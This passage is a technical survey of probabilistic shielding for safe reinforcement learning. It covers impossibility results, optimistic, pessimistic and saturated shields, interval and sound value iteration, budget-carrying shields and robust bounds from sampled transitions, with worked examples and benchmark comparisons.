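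*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that, for tractability, its shield ignores the risk accumulated before the current state.

### The impossibility theorem

The obvious repair is to give the shield a memory. Heck and colleagues studied how much this can achieve. Their definition of a shield is very general. It takes the full history of the run, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its past actions, together with the choice the agent now proposes, and returns the choice to execute. They ask for two guarantees, given a limit $p$ on the probability that a run ever reaches an unsafe state:

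- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded run fails with probability at most $p$.
- **Strong permissiveness:** the shield never changes a policy that already meets the limit by itself.

When $p = 0$, the classical shield provides both. Heck and colleagues prove that for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small MDP in which no shield can provide both.

For $p = 0.5$, the MDP works as follows. From the first state, chance sends the agent to one of two states, here called Left and Right, with equal probability. In each, the agent can stop, which is safe, or gamble, which certainly leads to an unsafe state. There are four policies without randomness:

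| Where the agent gambles | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 |
| Left only | 0.5 |
| Right only | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

Suppose the agent is at Left and proposes to gamble. A permissive shield must allow this, because blocking it would interfere with the policy that gambles only at Left, and that policy is within the limit. By the same argument, the shield must allow gambling at Right. It therefore also allows an agent to gamble in both places, and that agent always fails.

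Giving the shield memory doesn't help, because the history at Left is the same for an agent that gambles only there and an agent that gambles everywhere. The two agents differ only in what they would have done at Right, which this run never reached. The probability of failure is a sum over all the branches a run could take, but a shield has a record of only one. When $p = 0$, this problem disappears because any risk on the observed branch breaks the limit, regardless of the other branches.

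Adding a chance event at the start extends the proof to other limits. For $p = 0.1$, for example, the run could fail immediately with probability 0.05, reach the choice between Left and Right with probability 0.1, and otherwise end safely. Gambling in one place then gives a total risk of exactly 0.10, and gambling in both gives 0.15.

The theorem applies to shields that use only the history and the currently proposed action. A shield with access to the agent's complete policy in advance could calculate that policy's risk without guessing about other branches. But a shield normally has to work for any policy, including one that changes during training.

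### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

No shield can offer both guarantees in every MDP, so Heck and colleagues built two shields, each of which keeps one guarantee and weakens the other. The two shields use different assumptions about the branches the run did not take.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible on those branches. It keeps a running total of how much riskier the agent's choices have been than the safest ones:

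$$
\text{incurred risk}=\sum_{i=0}^{t}\Pr(h_i)\,\bigl(r^{\min}(s_i,d_{i})-r^{\min}(s_i)\bigr).
$$

Here $s_i$ is the state after $i$ steps, $d_i$ is the agent's choice in that state (possibly a random mixture of actions), and $\Pr(h_i)$ is the probability of the path up to that point, given the choices made along it. All risks are long-run. The shield allows a choice if the total stays at or below $p-r^{\min}(s_0)$, the limit minus the lowest achievable risk. Otherwise it allows only the safest actions.

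In the four-state example with $p = 0.10$, the allowance is 0.10 − 0.079 = 0.021. The first "long" adds 0.018, so the shield allows it. If the agent is still at Start and proposes "long" again, this adds 0.9 × 0.018 and brings the total to 0.035. That is above the allowance, so the shield blocks the action and the agent has to take "short". The shield therefore approves "long" only once instead of endlessly.

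This shield never interferes with a policy that is within the limit, because the policy's extra risk is a sum over all branches and the part from any one path can't exceed the total. The safety guarantee is weaker. It ensures only that, on every path, some safe policy could have made the same choices so far. In the Left and Right example, gambling at Left uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, exactly the allowance, and so does gambling at Right. The shield therefore allows an agent to gamble in both places, even though that agent always fails.

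The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible on the other branches. It adds up how much safer the agent's choices have been than the worst ones:

$$
\text{incurred safety}=\sum_{i=0}^{t}\Pr(h_i)\,\bigl(r^{\max}(s_i)-r^{\max}(s_i,d_{i})\bigr).
$$

A choice passes once this total reaches $r^{\max}(s_0)-p$. Until then, the agent may take only the safest actions.

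In the four-state example, the maximum long-run risk at Start is 1, so the agent needs a total of 0.90. Taking "short" leads straight to Goal with probability 0.7, which contributes 0.7 to the total. If the agent lands on Edge and proposes to "push on", that would add only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, for a total of 0.85, so the shield imposes "recover" instead. If the agent then gets back to Start, takes "short" and lands on Edge again, the second "short" has added 0.24 × 0.7 = 0.168, bringing the total to 0.868. "Push on" now adds 0.072 × 0.5 = 0.036, which makes 0.904, so the shield allows it. Calculated directly, the risk is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 from the first visit to Edge and 0.036 from the second, so the run fails with probability 0.096, just under the limit.

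The pessimistic shield keeps every run within the limit, but it may interfere with a safe policy whenever some unsafe policy would have made the same choices so far. In the Left and Right example, it never lets the agent gamble.

Both shields are cheap to run. They need the minimum or maximum risk of each state, computed once, and a running total.

### Saturated shields

Blocking both gambles is stricter than the limit requires, since a shield could allow gambling at Left if it always blocked gambling at Right. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. The Left and Right example has infinitely many saturated shields. For any number $q$ between 0 and 1, a shield can let the agent gamble with probability up to $q$ at Left and up to $1-q$ at Right. The total risk is then at most $0.5q+0.5(1-q)=0.5$. None of these shields is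 more permissive than another, so the designer has to decide how to divide the allowed risk between Left and Right.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP in which some policy meets the limit. The general proof relies on the axiom of choice and doesn't provide a way to find one, so they approach saturation step by step. Their offline method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions and works through a log of choices that an agent has proposed. For each choice, it calculates the risk of the worst policy the shield would allow if it also allowed that choice, and permits the choice if this risk is within the limit. If the log contains a gamble at Left and another at Right, the method accepts whichever comes first and rejects the other.

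An online version needs no log. It starts with only the safest actions and extends its list after each episode, so it blocks a new choice the first time the agent proposes it and may allow that choice from the next episode on.

Extending the list during an episode would be faster, but Heck and colleagues prove that it is unsafe. In a run that goes to Left, the shield would accept the gamble there because gambling only at Left is within the limit. It would accept the gamble at Right for the same reason in a run that goes there. The shield would therefore let an agent gamble in every run, and every run would fail. Updating between episodes avoids this because the shield fixes its list before the run goes randomly to Left or Right.

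### The experimental comparison

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on four models with known probabilities: a corridor with a pit (15 states), a power-management problem (797 states) and two drone-delivery grids (1,859 and about 87,000 states). In each model, they used an agent trained only for reward ("greedy"), one trained to prefer safe choices ("timid") and one that acted at random. They tested each agent with three limits per model, for a total of 36 combinations of model, agent and limit.

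The comparison includes the classical shield, the relative shield of Jansen and colleagues, and an additive version of the relative shield. The additive version allows an action if its risk exceeds the lowest available risk by no more than a fixed margin. In a state where some action has no risk, this is the same as checking risk against an absolute threshold.

Each cell below gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of the agent's proposed actions that the shield allowed. All rows are for the greedy agent.

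| Model and limit | No shield | Classical | Additive | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.10 | 0.125 | 0 / 2% | 0 / 2% | 0.100 / 20% | 0.100 / 20% | 0 / 2% |
| Power, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 / 77% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.047 / 84% | 0.050 / 85% | 0.044 / 84% |
| Small drone grid, 0.20 | 0.240 | 0 / 21% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.160 / 54% | 0.200 / 66% | 0.054 / 24% |
| Large drone grid, 0.20 | 0.912 | 0 / 16% | 0.139 / 92% | 0.197 / 73% | 0.200 / 74% | 0 / 16% |

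The additive shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. In the power-management model, it blocked none of the greedy agent's actions at any of the three limits, even 0.01, so the risk stayed at 0.479. In the corridor, at a limit of 0.10, it blocked as much as the classical shield. The relative shield matched the classical one throughout, because every model had a policy with zero risk and any multiple of zero is zero.

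The optimistic shield exceeded the limit in about half the combinations, in some by wide margins. With the random agent in the corridor, the risk was 0.73 under all three limits. The pessimistic shield was always safe but allowed practically the same actions as the classical one. The offline and online shields stayed within the limits and were usually more permissive than any other safe shield. The online shield was only slightly stricter than the offline one. The memoryless column shows results for a version of the offline shield that does not use the history. This version was sometimes as permissive as the full one, as in the power-management model, and sometimes far stricter.

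These results make the offline shield look somewhat better than it is, because Heck and colleagues built it from a million steps of the same agent they then tested. Every model had a risk-free policy, so the experiments also provide little evidence about systems in which some risk is unavoidable. The share of allowed actions measures how much freedom the agent has, not how much reward it earns, so a shield that blocks a few crucial actions could look better in the table than it is.

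### The case for checking one action at a time

The per-action check gives a weak guarantee, but it is fast and uses little memory. It stores one number for each state and action, and each check takes one comparison. In tests by Heck and colleagues, the additive shield handled between 2,200 and 3,000 proposals per second, including simulation time, and added at most 14 MB of memory. The online shield handled between 700 and 1,800 and added up to 432 MB. The online shield also slows down as episodes get longer, and on the small drone grid it dropped from 2,200 proposals per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes. Even 300 per second is fast enough for many robots, so the lower speed matters mainly for long runs and for training, where an agent may take many millions of steps.

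A memoryless check also treats a state the same way every time, and it can allow a choice without first observing it. On the large drone grid it allowed 92% of the greedy agent's actions, compared with 74% for the offline shield, and kept the risk at 0.139, below the limit of 0.20. The simple check was clearly the better shield here, although nobody could have known this from the check alone.

A threshold check can also prevent many accidents without guaranteeing a particular bound on the probability of failure. Jansen and colleagues tested shielding in a warehouse where an automated forklift had to avoid others while delivering packages. Shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful episodes from 16% to 71%. That may be all a designer needs to lose fewer forklifts during training, but it isn't enough to certify that a run fails with probability at most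 5%.

The benefit may also not last once the shield is removed. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of the game Snake, some with a shield and some without, and then compared how they behaved with no shield in place. In most experiments, the agents trained with a shield behaved less safely. An agent that never experiences the result of a blocked action has no reason to avoid it. The researchers tried adding a penalty for every blocked action, but the problem persisted. They conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training.

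The methods in the following sections extend the guarantee to the whole run in two ways. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the agent carry a violation budget from state to state. Goodall and Belardinelli choose thresholds whose sum over all steps stays within the limit, for example $p/T$ at each step of an episode of length $T$.

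## Known dynamics: computing the bound from above

When a designer knows every transition probability, the remaining difficulty is computing a bound that is inductive and close to the true minimum risk, in reasonable time for a large model. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall solve this problem in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, then use the bound to keep the risk of a whole run within the threshold. Linear programming could give the exact minimum, but it scales poorly, so they use improved forms of value iteration.

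### Why value iteration stops too early

Value iteration applies the Bellman operator repeatedly and approaches the long-run risk from below, so stopping it early underestimates the risk. Programs usually stop when an iteration changes no value by more than a small tolerance.

In the four-state example, the third round raises the value at Start from 0.02 to 0.038 and the value at Edge from 0.20 to 0.216. Both changes are smaller than 0.02, so with that tolerance the program stops and reports 0.038 for Start. The true value is 0.079, so the error is about twice the tolerance. Values that change little in one round may still be far from the true values.

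The error can be far larger than the tolerance. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran two widely used verification programs, PRISM and Storm, on a small model whose true probability is 0.75. With a tolerance of one millionth, both returned 0.7248. With a tolerance 100 times smaller, they returned 0.7497. The output does not show how far off either answer is.

### Interval iteration

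Interval iteration runs a second sequence from above. It starts at 1 for every state whose risk is unknown and applies the same operator. Since the operator is monotone, the lower sequence stays at or below the true risk and the upper sequence stays at or above it. In the example, with Goal fixed at 0 and Fall at 1, the two sequences are:

| Round | Start, lower | Start, upper | Edge, lower | Edge, upper | Largest gap |
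|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.440 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.132 | 0.216 | 0.320 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.096 | 0.230 | 0.306 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.245 | 0.277 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.255 | 0.273 | 0.018 |
| 7 | 0.077 | 0.082 | 0.259 | 0.266 | 0.008 |

The lower sequence counts a run as a failure only if it has already reached Fall. The upper sequence counts every run that has not yet reached Goal, so the gap between the two comes from runs that have reached neither state. After one round, for example, the upper value at Start is 0.30 because the agent can reach Goal in one step with probability at most 0.7.

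The gap also provides a sound stopping rule. If the designer wants every value within 0.01 of the truth, the program stops after round seven. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) describes a version that checks the gap only at the initial state. That is enough for a question about the initial state, but a shield uses the bound at every state the agent visits. At round six, the gap is already below 0.01 at Start but still 0.018 at Edge.

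Every row of upper values is inductive, because the first update cannot raise values that start at 1 and, by monotonicity, no later update raises them either. If a program runs out of time, the shield can therefore use the current upper values, and it will be safe but stricter than necessary.

A designer may be able to stop before the sequences meet. By round four, the lower value at Start is 0.056, so no policy can satisfy a long-run threshold of 0.05. The upper value is 0.096, so some policy satisfies a threshold of 0.10.

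### Cycles the agent can stay in forever

The method depends on fixing Goal at 0 in advance, as in the table. Updates never change the value at Goal, so if it started at 1, it would stay at 1, and so would the values at Start and Edge, giving a valid but useless bound.

The same problem arises when the agent can choose to stay in a cycle. Suppose Start had an extra action, "wait", that always keeps the agent at Start. The true minimum risk at Start would be 0, because an agent that waits forever never falls. But "wait" only copies the current upper value of Start into the next round, so it can never lower that value. The upper sequence would still settle at 0.079, and the lower sequence would stay at 0.

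A program therefore has to find these cycles before it starts iterating. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) describes this step for the minimum risk. The program looks for end components, which are sets of states within which the agent can move around forever. If an end component contains no unsafe state, its minimum risk is 0, and the program merges it into a single safe state that the agent never leaves. Finding end components requires knowing only which transitions are possible, not how likely they are.

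This shortcut would be wrong for the maximum risk, because the riskiest policy may leave the cycle. The program instead merges each end component into one state and keeps the actions that lead out of it. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) point out in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that rebuilding the model this way takes extra memory. A shield that uses the minimum risk doesn't need this extra memory, since it only has to set some values to 0.

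### How long interval iteration takes

After this preparation, every run eventually ends in a safe or an unsafe absorbing state, whatever the agent does. In the example, every action at Edge can end the run in one step. The action "Long" at Start cannot, but it can lead to Edge. The smallest transition probability is 0.1, so from either state the run ends within two steps with probability at least 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability that the run has not ended after $2i$ steps is at most $0.99^i$, and this also limits the gap.

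By this argument, which Kohlen and colleagues prove in general form, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes at most 918 rounds; it actually takes seven. Kohlen and colleagues report that most models converge much faster than the formula's worst case. One exception is Quatmann and Katoen's small model, on which interval iteration needed about 300,000 rounds.

The theory also assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round. Kohlen and colleagues round every upper value up and every lower value down, so both remain valid bounds. But the two sequences may then stop changing before they meet. If we round to two decimals in the example, the upper values stop at 0.09 and 0.28 and the lower ones at 0.07 and 0.25. The upper pair is the inductive bound from the earlier sections, and more iterations would not improve it. In double precision, the remaining gap is usually too small to matter.

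Kohlen and colleagues proved their implementation correct in Isabelle/HOL, from the mathematics down to the low-level code, and found its speed competitive with unverified tools. The proof was worthwhile because the published pseudocode for a related algorithm contained an omission that showed up on only one of 78 benchmark models.

### Sound value iteration

Interval iteration treats every undecided run as a certain failure, which is very pessimistic. Quatmann and Katoen replace that assumption with a better estimate. If the agent always takes "short" at Start and "recover" at Edge, then after two steps from Start it has fallen with probability 0.06 and is undecided with probability 0.24. Interval iteration therefore gives an upper bound of 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30.

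Let $x_k(s)$ be the probability of having fallen within $k$ steps of $s$, and $y_k(s)$ the probability of still being undecided. If $u$ is the highest long-run risk at any undecided state, then at the state with that risk

$$
u\;\le\; x_k(s)+y_k(s)\,u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u\;\le\;\frac{x_k(s)}{1-y_k(s)} .
$$

Nobody knows in advance which state has the highest risk, so the program takes the largest of these fractions over all undecided states. With $k=2$, the fractions are 0.06/0.76 = 0.079 at Start and 0.2/0.76 = 0.263 at Edge, so no undecided run has a risk above 0.263. The bound at Start falls from 0.30 to 0.06 + 0.24 × 0.263 = 0.123.

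When the agent has choices, the algorithm must also check that its current choice of actions would still be best under the new estimate of $u$. On 130 benchmark problems, Quatmann and Katoen found that sound value iteration was about 20% faster on average than interval iteration. The difference can be much larger. On a small model without choices, sound value iteration found the exact answer of 0.75 after three rounds.

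However, the upper bound from sound value iteration is not always inductive. In the example, the bound after two steps is 0.123 at Start and 0.263 at Edge, and one update raises the value at Edge to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.123 = 0.298. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists sound value iteration among the methods for computing an inductive bound, but a designer who uses it should check that the bound is inductive before building a shield on it.

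### Optimistic value iteration

Ordinary value iteration usually ends close to the right answer but does not prove that it has. Hartmanns and Kaminski's method guesses an upper bound by adding a small margin to the resulting lower values, then applies the Bellman operator once. If no value rises, the guess is inductive and therefore a valid upper bound. If every value rises, the method rejects the guess, runs value iteration with a smaller tolerance and tries again. If some values rise and others fall, it keeps applying the operator until it can accept or reject the guess, or until it gives up on it.

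With the tolerance and margin both set to 0.02, value iteration in the example first stops after round three. With Goal kept at 0, the guess is 0.058 at Start and 0.236 at Edge. An update raises these values to 0.071 and 0.246, so the method rejects the guess. It then lowers the tolerance to about 0.009, and value iteration stops after round seven. The new guess is 0.097 at Start and 0.279 at Edge. An update lowers both values, to 0.084 and 0.277, which proves that the new guess is an upper bound.

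This method can start without the search for cycles, but it is not guaranteed to finish, because a guess can be valid without ever becoming inductive. Hartmanns and Kaminski did not encounter this on any of their benchmarks. In most cases the proof added less than 50% to the running time of ordinary value iteration. When all methods ran on the same prepared models, theirs was faster than interval and sound value iteration on all but six of 47 reachability problems. When they included preparation time, no method was clearly the fastest.

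*Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2022) adapts the method to models with two opposing players. It limits the number of attempts to verify each guess and halves the tolerance after a failure.

### The budget-carrying shield

With an inductive bound $x$, the designer can build the shield. It adds a violation budget $b$ to each state, so the agent is now in a pair $(s,b)$. The run starts at $(s_0,p)$, where $p$ is the threshold. At each step, the agent chooses a probability $d(a)$ for each action and a budget $b(s')$ for each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if

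$$
\sum_a d(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s')\;\le\; b
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
x(s')\le b(s')\le 1\ \text{ for every } s'.
$$

In words, the average next budget may not exceed the current one, and no state may receive less than its bound.

Suppose the agent is at Start with $p = 0.10$, and the bound is 0.09 at Start and 0.28 at Edge. "Long" requires at least 0.109, so the agent cannot choose it with certainty. It can choose "short", which requires only 0.084. If it does so and gives Goal a budget of 0, it can give Edge up to 0.10/0.3 = 0.333.

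Suppose the agent lands on Edge with that budget. "Push on" requires 0.5, which is too much. "Recover" leads to Fall with probability 0.2, and Fall always requires a budget of 1, so this outcome uses 0.2 of the agent's budget. That leaves 0.333 − 0.2 = 0.133 for the return to Start, which happens with probability 0.8, so the agent can give Start a budget of 0.133/0.8 = 0.167.

The possible outcomes after these two steps are:

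| State | Probability | Budget | Probability × budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Start | 0.24 | 0.167 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.10, the original budget. An agent that returns to Start has a larger budget than it began with, because the runs that reached Goal received none. It can now take "long", which the shield blocked at the beginning.

The agent can also mix actions. At the start of the run, with the smallest allowed budgets for the next states, it can take "long" with probability up to 0.64 and "short" otherwise, since 0.64 × 0.109 + 0.36 × 0.084 = 0.10. The agent never needs to mix more than two actions at a time, so the implementation uses a neural network that outputs a preferred action and one alternative. If the preferred action alone is too risky, the shield calculates the highest probability with which the agent can take it.

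This shield is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues, which covers shields that see only the history and the current proposal. In their example, an agent under this shield has to divide its budget between Left and Right before chance sends it to one of them. With a limit of 0.5, it can give either one a budget of 1 and the other 0, but it cannot give both a budget of 1.

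### Why the whole run stays within the threshold

Let $f_n(s,b)$ be the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state within $n$ steps of starting from $(s,b)$. The claim is that $f_n(s,b)\le b$ for every $n$.

For $n=0$, the probability is 1 at an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. An unsafe state always has a budget of 1, because $x$ equals 1 there, so the claim holds. Now suppose that it holds for $n$. From a safe state,

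$$
f_{n+1}(s,b)=\mathbb E\bigl[f_n(s',b')\bigr]\;\le\;\mathbb E\bigl[b'\bigr]\;\le\; b ,
$$

where $(s',b')$ is the next state and its budget. The first inequality is the assumption, and the second is the shield's condition on the expected budget. By induction, the claim holds for every $n$, and letting $n$ grow gives the long-run result. A run that starts with budget $p$ therefore reaches an unsafe state with probability at most $p$.

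*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves this for policies that depend only on the current state and budget. The same reasoning covers an agent whose policy changes during a run, because no permitted choice can raise the expected budget. The guarantee therefore also holds during training.

This proof doesn't use inductiveness. If the bound weren't inductive, the shield would still never allow too much risk, but it could reach the deadlock described earlier, where it must block every choice. With the inductive bound, the agent has a permitted choice even at Edge with the minimum budget of 0.28, because "recover" requires only 0.272. It can use the remaining 0.008 to take "push on" with a probability of about 3.5%.

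According to the paper, training under the shield incurs no constraint violations, but accidents can still happen because a violation means a policy with a failure probability above $p$. One of the experiments below has a threshold of 0.01 and trains for 200,000 steps in episodes of at most 600 steps. That is at least 333 episodes, so the guarantee allows an average of more than three failures over the whole run.

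### What happens to reward as the bound tightens

Taking "long" once and then acting as safely as possible has a true risk of 0.097, which is within a threshold of 0.10. But with the bound of 0.09 and 0.28, the shield blocks this plan because "long" requires a threshold of at least 0.109. With the tighter bound of 0.08 and 0.265, "long" requires only 0.0985, so the shield allows it.

If the bound is the exact minimum risk, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that meet the threshold. Any policy that meets the threshold can pass the shield by giving each next state a budget equal to the policy's actual risk from that state. The budget also serves as a memory of the past, which the best safe policy may need because later rewards are discounted but later failures are not.

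As an inexact bound approaches the true minimum, the best reward under the shield approaches the best safe reward, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the threshold. If the threshold were exactly 3/38, the minimum risk at Start, the shield could be built with the exact bound but not with one that is even slightly too high at Start. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, but the later formula in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* limits the loss for a given gap.

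### The experiments

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall computed their bounds by interval iteration and trained agents in six environments:

| Environment | States | Threshold | Longest episode | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb 1 | 81 | 0.05 | 100 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb 2 | 900 | 0.05 | 250 | 100,000 |
| Bridge 1 | 400 | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
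| Bridge 2 | 400 | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
| Pac-Man | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

In media streaming, the agent has to keep a data buffer from running empty, and an episode becomes unsafe if the agent uses the fast refill more than 20 times. In the colour bomb tasks, it has to reach coloured zones without stepping on a bomb. In the bridge tasks, it has to get past lava, and each move has a 4% chance of going in a random wrong direction. The safety model for Pac-Man leaves out the coins, as Jansen and colleagues had done.

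The experiments combined the shield with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm, and compared this combination with three alternatives: PPO alone; PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty for unsafe behaviour and adjusts its weight during training; and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which builds the safety limit into each policy update.

The shielded agent stayed within the threshold in every environment, during and after training. In the colour bomb and bridge tasks, its reward reached or nearly reached the maximum of 1. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the safety limit but earned much less reward in every environment.

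In most tasks, the shielded agent learned only slightly more slowly than PPO alone, but in the bridge tasks it took much longer. PPO found the shortest route, straight up past the lava, almost at once because it ignored the danger. The shielded agent had to find the bridge in one version and a way around the lava in the other.

The shield had one advantage in this comparison because it received the transition probabilities that matter for safety, while PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had to learn from experience. The researchers suggest that very strict limits slow these two methods down, so they ran further tests with a threshold of 0.5. CPO then reached the best policy in media streaming and the first colour bomb task, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either. In the second colour bomb task and both bridge tasks, neither method converged within a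 million steps. These extra results are averages of only three runs.

The paper also reports inconsistent limits for the media-streaming test. Its main table gives a threshold of 0.001, but its appendix lists a cost limit of 0.01 for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. If both numbers are right, these two methods had a limit ten times looser than the shielded agent's and still earned less reward.

### The price

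The shield makes the learning problem larger. A budget can be any number in a range, so even the four-state example becomes a model with infinitely many states. With each action, the agent must also choose a budget for every possible next state. An agent that has not yet learned to divide its budget well will waste some of it. For example, if the agent is at Start with a budget of 0.10 and gives Goal a budget of 0.02, it wastes 0.014 and can give Edge at most 0.287 instead of 0.333. Such mistakes reduce reward but do not make the agent less safe.

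*SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli) extends the method to several hazards with separate limits and to rules that nest one probability inside another, such as "with probability 0.9, always stay where the chance of avoiding a collision is at least 0.99". The agent then carries a separate budget for each probability in the rule. Lowering one risk may raise another, so a single bound per state is not enough. For each state, the shield needs a set of combinations of risks that some policy can achieve.

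The most demanding requirement is that the designer know the safety dynamics, meaning every transition probability that affects whether the agent reaches an unsafe state. The designer doesn't need to know how the agent earns reward, which is why the Pac-Man model could leave out the coins. But an error in the safety dynamics undermines the proof. Suppose "short" really leads to Edge with probability 0.4 instead of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.10, the shield still lets the agent take "short" at Start and "recover" at Edge throughout the run, although the risk of that policy is about 0.118, which exceeds the threshold.

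## Unknown dynamics: worst-case bounds from sampled transitions

If the designer of a shield doesn't know the transition probabilities, a program can try each action many times and count how often it leads to each state. These counts narrow each probability down to a range. The shield then uses the highest risk possible with probabilities in these ranges. This is an upper bound on the true risk as long as the true probabilities lie within the ranges.

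### From counts to ranges

Suppose a program tries action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n$ times and records how often it lands in a next state $s'$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, limits how far the observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. The two differ by more than $\eta$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\eta^2}$. If the designer accepts an error probability of $\tau$, the range extends on each side of the observed frequency by

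$$
\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2n}} .
$$

Because of the square root, halving the width of a range takes four times as many samples.

As explained earlier, all the ranges have to be right together, so the designer chooses a total error $\delta$ and divides it among them.

The four-state example has four pairs of state and action with unknown probabilities: "short" and "long" at Start, and "recover" and "push on" at Edge. Each pair has only two possible next states, so a range for one probability also gives the range for the other, and four ranges are enough. If the total error of 5% is split evenly, each range may be wrong with probability at most 1.25%. After 100 samples per pair, $\eta$ is 0.159. If "short" led to Edge in 30 of its 100 samples, the range for that probability is 0.141 to 0.459.

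*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) divides the error over transitions instead of pairs. The example would then need eight ranges, and $\eta$ would be 0.170. The difference is small because $\eta$ depends on the number of ranges only through a logarithm. Even with a million times as many pairs, $\eta$ would less than double for the same number of samples per pair.

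An MDP with such ranges is an interval MDP, which is a kind of robust MDP. A robust MDP has a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible distributions over next states for each state $s$ and action $a$. In an interval MDP, this set contains every distribution whose probabilities lie within the ranges.

### The worst case within the ranges

The risk calculation now becomes a game. The agent chooses the action with the lowest risk, and an imaginary adversary then chooses the distribution in $\mathcal P(s,a)$ that makes this risk as high as possible. The robust Bellman operator performs one round of this game:

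$$
(\mathcal B_R x)(s)=\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe,}\\
\min_a\,\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,x(s') & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

With ranges, the worst distribution is easy to find. The program gives every next state its lowest allowed probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the riskiest next states first, up to their upper limits. According to Galesloot and colleagues, the verification programs PRISM and Storm support worst-case calculations on interval MDPs.

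Suppose the observed frequencies in the example equal the true probabilities. With 100 samples per pair, the worst-case probability of falling under "recover" is 0.2 + 0.159 = 0.359, and the worst-case probability of reaching Edge under "short" is 0.3 + 0.159 = 0.459. The bound on the two-step risk of "short" is therefore 0.459 × 0.359 = 0.165, compared with a true risk of 0.06.

The same calculation with more samples gives:

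| Samples per pair | $\eta$ | Two-step bound for "short" | Long-run bound at Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.234 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.088 | 0.119 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.068 | 0.091 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| exact probabilities | 0 | 0.060 | 0.079 |

The adversary raises the bound because it can set every transition probability to the worst end of its range at once, and can choose differently each time the agent returns to a state. In the real environment the probabilities are fixed, and they would all lie at the worst end only if the sampling were very unlucky.

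### Why the result is an upper bound

Suppose that $x$ is inductive for the robust operator, so that $\mathcal B_R x\le x$ at every state, and that the true distribution $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ lies in $\mathcal P(s,a)$ for every state and action. The maximum over a set is at least the value for any member of the set, so

$$
\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s')\;\le\;\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,x(s').
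$$

Taking the minimum over actions on both sides gives $\mathcal B x\le\mathcal B_R x\le x$, where $\mathcal B$ is the ordinary Bellman operator of the true MDP. So $x$ is also inductive for the true MDP and, by the earlier proof, is at least the true minimum risk at every state.

This argument depends on the data only through the assumption that the true distributions lie in the sets. That assumption holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, so the bound is valid with the same confidence. Galesloot and colleagues state the result for each state separately, but the proof covers all states at once, because the bound is valid at every state whenever all the ranges are correct. With a fixed horizon, the designer applies $\mathcal B_R$ once per step, and the same comparison holds at each step.

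### What the designer must know beforehand

*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) introduced sampled upper and lower bounds for an unlimited horizon. Its two algorithms start with an upper bound of 1 and a lower bound of 0 wherever the reachability probability is unknown. They then simulate runs and update the bounds of the states and actions along each run.

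One algorithm is given the transition probabilities and uses simulation only to select which states to explore. Its bounds are always correct. On a model of a wireless network with about five million states, it visited at most about 2,000 states and finished in about half a second, while PRISM took 83 seconds.

The other algorithm can only observe runs. Once it has tried an action $m$ times, it averages the upper bounds of the $m$ next states it reached and adds a small margin so that the result probably stays above the true value. It doesn't need a list of possible transitions, but it does need the available actions in each state, limits on the number of states and the number of actions per state, and a positive lower bound on the transition probabilities.

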